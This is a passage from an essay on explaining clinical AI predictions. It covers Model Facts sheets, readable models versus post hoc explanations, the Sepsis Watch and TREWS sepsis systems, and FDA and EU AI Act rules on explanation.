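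In its guidance on clinicians' confidence in AI, Health Education England, which trained staff for the National Health Service, gives the example of a model that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. The model's heatmaps highlight the same regions for most patients, whether or not a lung has collapsed and wherever the collapse is. They show which regions the model generally uses, but a doctor would read one as a finding about her patient. Health Education England suggests that it may be safer to assume that individual predictions cannot be explained.

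Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mostly to images. Nobody knows which feature of a highlighted kidney affected the model's output, whereas a glucose level in a health record has a clear meaning, so a clinician can consider whether it is a sensible reason. The distinction is fair, but it defends only part of the explanation. The woman's doctor knows what a breathing rate of 26 means but still has no way to judge whether 16 points is the right weight for it.

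Their other reply is more persuasive. Clinicians who see individual explanations can report odd ones, and the reports may lead the AI expert to a fault that affects many patients. The doctor only has to press a button, not diagnose the fault at the bedside, but someone has to read the reports.

A hospital that shows clinicians only a model's prediction still has to tell them what the prediction is for. Duke University's health system does this on one page. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed the "Model Facts" label so that clinicians know how and when they should or shouldn't use a model's output. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke's sheets cover the model's version, how it calculates risk, its validation results, directions for use and warnings.

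An early sheet, described in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, accompanied a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die in hospital. The sheet warned clinicians not to use the model to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit anyone's care. As with the asthma patients, treatment may have saved some of the people in the data, so the model could predict a low risk for someone who needs that treatment. A list of one patient's features wouldn't show this danger.

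A sheet like this works only if clinicians can find it when they need it. Participants interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted information about the model to be available at all times, preferably inside the software. They also suggested replacing developers' jargon with statistical terms that clinicians already know, such as false positives.

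The sheet also can't warn a doctor that her own patient is unusual. Health Education England recommends that software do this by comparing each patient with the training data. Its example is a model that looks for lung tumours but was trained without any X-rays of people who have had part of a lung removed. For such a patient, the software should tell the doctor to rely on the result less than usual. The model's stated confidence can't replace this warning, because it can be high even when the result is wrong for a patient unlike those in the training data.

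### A model that clinicians can read

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes her central argument that an explanation matching everything a black box computes would be the same as the black box, so nobody would need the original. On this argument, an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

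This is a strong argument against offering a small decision tree as a summary of a complex model, but a weaker one against a local explanation, which has to be right about only one patient. In the two-input model from earlier, entering a normal blood pressure for the patient with both signs lowers her predicted risk from 40% to 15%. That statement is completely faithful to the model, although nobody could reconstruct the model from it.

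Blackman and Veerapen object to readable models on mathematical grounds. If $F$ is the set of all possible models for a task, $R$ is the set of readable ones and $P(f)$ is the performance of model $f$, then

$$\max_{f\in R}P(f)\;\le\;\max_{f\in F}P(f)$$

The best readable model can equal the best model overall but never beat it, because every readable model also belongs to $F$. However, developers never search all of $F$, and with limited data they may find a better model by searching a smaller set. The inequality is also not an argument against post hoc explanations, because they leave the model unchanged.

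The difference has to be measured for each task. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that was as accurate as the best machine learning methods and as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score. The difference was large on the wards in the Yale comparison, where staff using NEWS would have had nearly twice as many high readings as staff using eCARTv5 in order to catch about as many deteriorations. Those extra alarms are a serious drawback, even though staff can add up NEWS by hand.

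But NEWS is an old score that uses a handful of vital signs, so its performance is weak evidence of how well a modern readable model would do. A hospital choosing a ward model should ask the developers to fit a readable one to the same data and inputs, and compare the two at the same threshold. If the readable model triggers only a few more false alarms, the hospital should probably choose it. The AI expert and the clinician could then work from the same model, and the expert would have no separate explanation method to test. The philosopher Grote compares readable models, post hoc explanations and reliance on proven accuracy alone, and considers readable models the most promising.

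A doctor could still mistake a readable model's points for the effects of treatment. People can also follow a model's arithmetic without noticing its errors, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in the experiment mentioned earlier.

### Reasons for contesting the advice

Suppose the woman's doctor thinks her risk is nearer 10% than 40%. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that an explanation makes it possible to resolve such a disagreement between the doctor and the machine, whichever is wrong. They fear that without one, doctors may follow the machine just to avoid having to answer for ignoring it. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* similarly argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial so that they can evaluate the conclusion.

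This is the best argument for attaching an explanation to every prediction, since a doctor can't always tell beforehand which ones she will want to contest. Blackman and Veerapen answer that consulting a model doesn't oblige a doctor to agree with it. They compare the model to a clinical guideline. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors depart from guidelines when a patient's circumstances call for it.

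The comparison shows that the doctor is free to disagree, but she also needs to know whether her disagreement comes from something the model doesn't account for. If her reason is the late painkiller, she only needs the line on the screen about what the model doesn't use. If she suspects a miscount, she can enter a new breathing rate and see whether and how much the 40% changes. The list of attributions helps most before she suspects a particular problem, because it shows her which readings are worth checking.

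Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations even though these only approximate the model. They point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and that people rely on those reasons anyway. But they also illustrate the weakness of insincere reasons with a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money when he is really worried about his job. Finding the money wouldn't change his mind. An unfaithful explanation misleads a doctor in the same way, because correcting the reading given in the explanation may not change the prediction.

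Their best evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the black box alone. They were also more likely to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Many other experiments left out the comparison with the black box alone, and this result is more favourable than most described earlier. Part of the reason may be that a lesion has a location, so a radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and see whether anything is there. Confirming that a patient is breathing fast, however, doesn't settle whether she will deteriorate.

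### Two sepsis systems in use

Two American hospital systems have put these choices into practice for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Duke launched Sepsis Watch on 5 November 2018, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which a 285-bed community hospital began using in 2017. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) and *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) report interviews with clinicians who had worked with these tools for months.

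| | Sepsis Watch | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen shows | A coloured card for each patient's level of risk | An alert, with the measurements in the model and their values |
| Reasons for this patient's score | None | Stars beside the most important measurements |
| First reader | A nurse elsewhere in the hospital, who checks the record and phones the emergency physician | The physicians and nurses treating the patient |
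| When it flags a patient | At high risk of sepsis within four hours, or once the patient meets the criteria | When the model predicts sepsis and an organ shows signs of failing |
| Clinicians interviewed | 7 physicians, 8 nurses | 13 physicians, 7 nurses |

The stars in TREWS are a local explanation. Like Occlusion-1, the software changes one value at a time, here to the population average, and stars the values that change the predicted risk most. Clinicians see no numbers or ranking, so they can't misread a percentage. However, if the model receives both the latest breathing rate and the highest one of the day, replacing either may change the predicted risk little because the other is still there, so breathing might not get a star even if it matters to the prediction.

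None of the clinicians using TREWS fully understood its machine learning. Some wrongly believed it checked each measurement against a fixed threshold. The clinicians did not think knowing the model's logic for an individual patient would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at which features mattered. Their trust came from watching the system work, from colleagues' recommendations and from studies of its accuracy. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled "the patients that I'm treating".

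The clinicians did use the system. Over two years at five hospitals, it produced 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. Henry and colleagues report that with most such systems, either users respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts or the hospital has to employ dedicated staff. Only 38% of the evaluated TREWS alerts ended in confirmed sepsis, so clinicians were evidently not accepting every alert. Everyone had the stars, so we can't tell whether the stars helped them decide. The clinicians' view that reasons wouldn't change their decisions is weak evidence, since people often misjudge what influences them.

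The timing of TREWS alerts may have mattered more. At clinicians' request, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. The warning came later, but a doctor who went to the bedside had something to verify. Sepsis Watch could flag patients who still looked well, and its nurses described physicians who saw stable vital signs and doubted the prediction.

The nurses who used Sepsis Watch liked it and thought it accurate. The emergency physicians trusted it less, and some wanted to know how it made a prediction. They sometimes asked the nurse on the phone, who couldn't answer because the software showed her only a colour. Even so, physicians who doubted a warning reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner.

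One physician, given no explanation, suspected that the Sepsis Watch algorithm gave blood cultures a great deal of weight, because a call came an hour after every order for them. In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, the validation study of Duke's model, a patient counted as septic only if someone had ordered a blood culture and the patient had two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure. The physician's order may simply have completed that definition. If so, an attribution for "blood culture" would have confirmed the physician's suspicion, whereas a sentence on how Duke defined sepsis would have cleared it up.

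Each set of interviews comes from one hospital. Four of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped design Sepsis Watch, and the paper on TREWS lists an affiliation with Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS. Some of the people interviewed about Sepsis Watch, and some of the researchers who reported on TREWS, therefore probably wanted the systems to succeed.

The reported results for patients can't show which display is better. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Clears AI-Based Sepsis Detection System for Approval* reports that acting on TREWS alerts can reduce deaths from sepsis in hospital by 18%. The page had stars whether or not clinicians acted, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the stars. For Sepsis Watch, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports a different outcome, better compliance with recommended treatment.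 The two systems also have different models, patients and staffing, and only one has a nurse who phones the doctor. To find out whether the stars save lives, researchers would have to switch them off for some patients and leave everything else the same.

### An explanation on request

The phone calls at Duke show why someone should be able to look up the reasons for a score, even if most clinicians never do. An explanation that opens on request keeps the ordinary screen short and takes up a doctor's time only when she has a question. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes a chat interface that explains a cardiovascular risk score on request. A clinician can ask which variables the score uses and whose data the developers used. After calculating a patient's risk, she can also ask for the reasons behind the result.

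The drawback of showing details only on request is that busy people don't ask for them. Clinicians using TREWS rarely had time for its more advanced features, and a doctor who misunderstands what a model predicts has no reason to look for a correction. The screen must therefore always show the definition of the outcome, the main missing inputs and any warning that the patient is unusual.

Offering explanations on request could also lead a doctor to drop a justified doubt. She will probably ask for reasons when a prediction surprises her, and she will get a list of accurate, worrying readings whether the model is right or wrong. Most of the experiments described earlier gave explanations with every case in a group, so they can't show what happens when clinicians choose whether to see them. A hospital could find out with the same kind of randomized test, by offering the button on only some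 of its alerts.

### What the law asks for

In the United States, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let the clinician "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Other conditions exclude any software that analyses medical images. A developer can still sell software that doesn't qualify after going through the FDA's process for devices.

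The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption recommended telling clinicians, in plain language, what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its algorithm works and how well it performed in studies. It also recommended pointing out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Most of this would fit on a Model Facts sheet, and none of it requires SHAP values. The guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, partly to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, so developers should work from the revised text.

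The FDA cleared TREWS as a device on 30 April 2026, in a category for software that aids in predicting or diagnosing sepsis (FDA, 2026). Clearance means that the agency found TREWS substantially equivalent to devices already legally on the market, but it does not show whether the stars help anyone. Cleared products, including eCARTv5, must follow the rules for devices and their labelling instead of the exemption's condition.

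The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to giving each reader a separate document. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. The developer of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, covering the system's design, data and testing, most of which would be familiar to an AI expert. The developer must also write instructions for the "deployer", in this case the hospital, including the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and the information needed to interpret its output. If the system can provide information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that ability too.

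Under the Act's right to explanation, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers listed high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients, but most medical devices count as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so it probably won't apply to most predictions on a ward. Where it does apply, a doctor might tell the patient that a warning score prompted the visit and that a rigid abdomen led to the scan. A SHAP chart would not answer the patient's question, because it explains the score, not the decision.

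The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for its requirements on the listed uses, and 2 August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Hospitals and developers need to check the amended text before planning around any of these dates.

Older European law is less clear. Blackman and Veerapen describe a dispute over whether the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The dispute arises because the clearest wording is in a recital, which isn't binding. They conclude that European fundamental rights rule out black boxes that make decisions about patients on their own, but not ones that a clinician consults.

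Liability worries doctors more directly. Some of the lawyers and ethicists in the same review fear that a doctor who followed or overruled a black box could not defend herself in court. Others reply that a court would ask whether she acted with reasonable skill and care. On that view, her best protection is a note of what she found at the bedside and why she acted on it, which she should write even if the software gives reasons.

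### Contents for each reader

For the ward model, the hospital could begin with a validated score, a short statement of the model's limits and an agreed response to a high score, and offer the reasons for a score on request. Little of this goes beyond the evidence, and the hospital can add or remove explanations after testing them on its own alerts. AI experts and clinicians should get the same definition of the outcome and the same warnings, word for word, so that they are talking about the same thing when a clinician reports a problem.

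| Item | AI expert | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and time period | Full definition, with the code that applies it | The same definition in one line, beside the risk |
| Approved uses and warnings | Same text as the clinician | Same text as the expert, one click away |
| Validation | Discrimination and calibration for each hospital and patient group | How often high scores prove right, and results for patients like hers |
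| Inputs | Every input, with its source and how often it is missing | The latest readings with their times, and the main things the model doesn't receive |
| Unusual patients | How each patient compares with the training data | A warning when her patient falls outside the tested groups |
| Response to a high score | Missed cases and false alarms at each threshold | What to do, and whom to call |
| Local explanations | All of them, with raw attributions, baseline, settings and repeated runs | Up to three reasons on request, withheld if they change between runs |
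| Group-level and whole-model explanations | Both, with plots of individual patients | In training material, away from the patient's screen |
| Doubtful predictions | Clinicians' reports, with the stored inputs and explanation | A button for reporting them |
| Changes to the model | Full version history and new test results | A notice when a change affects how to use the score |
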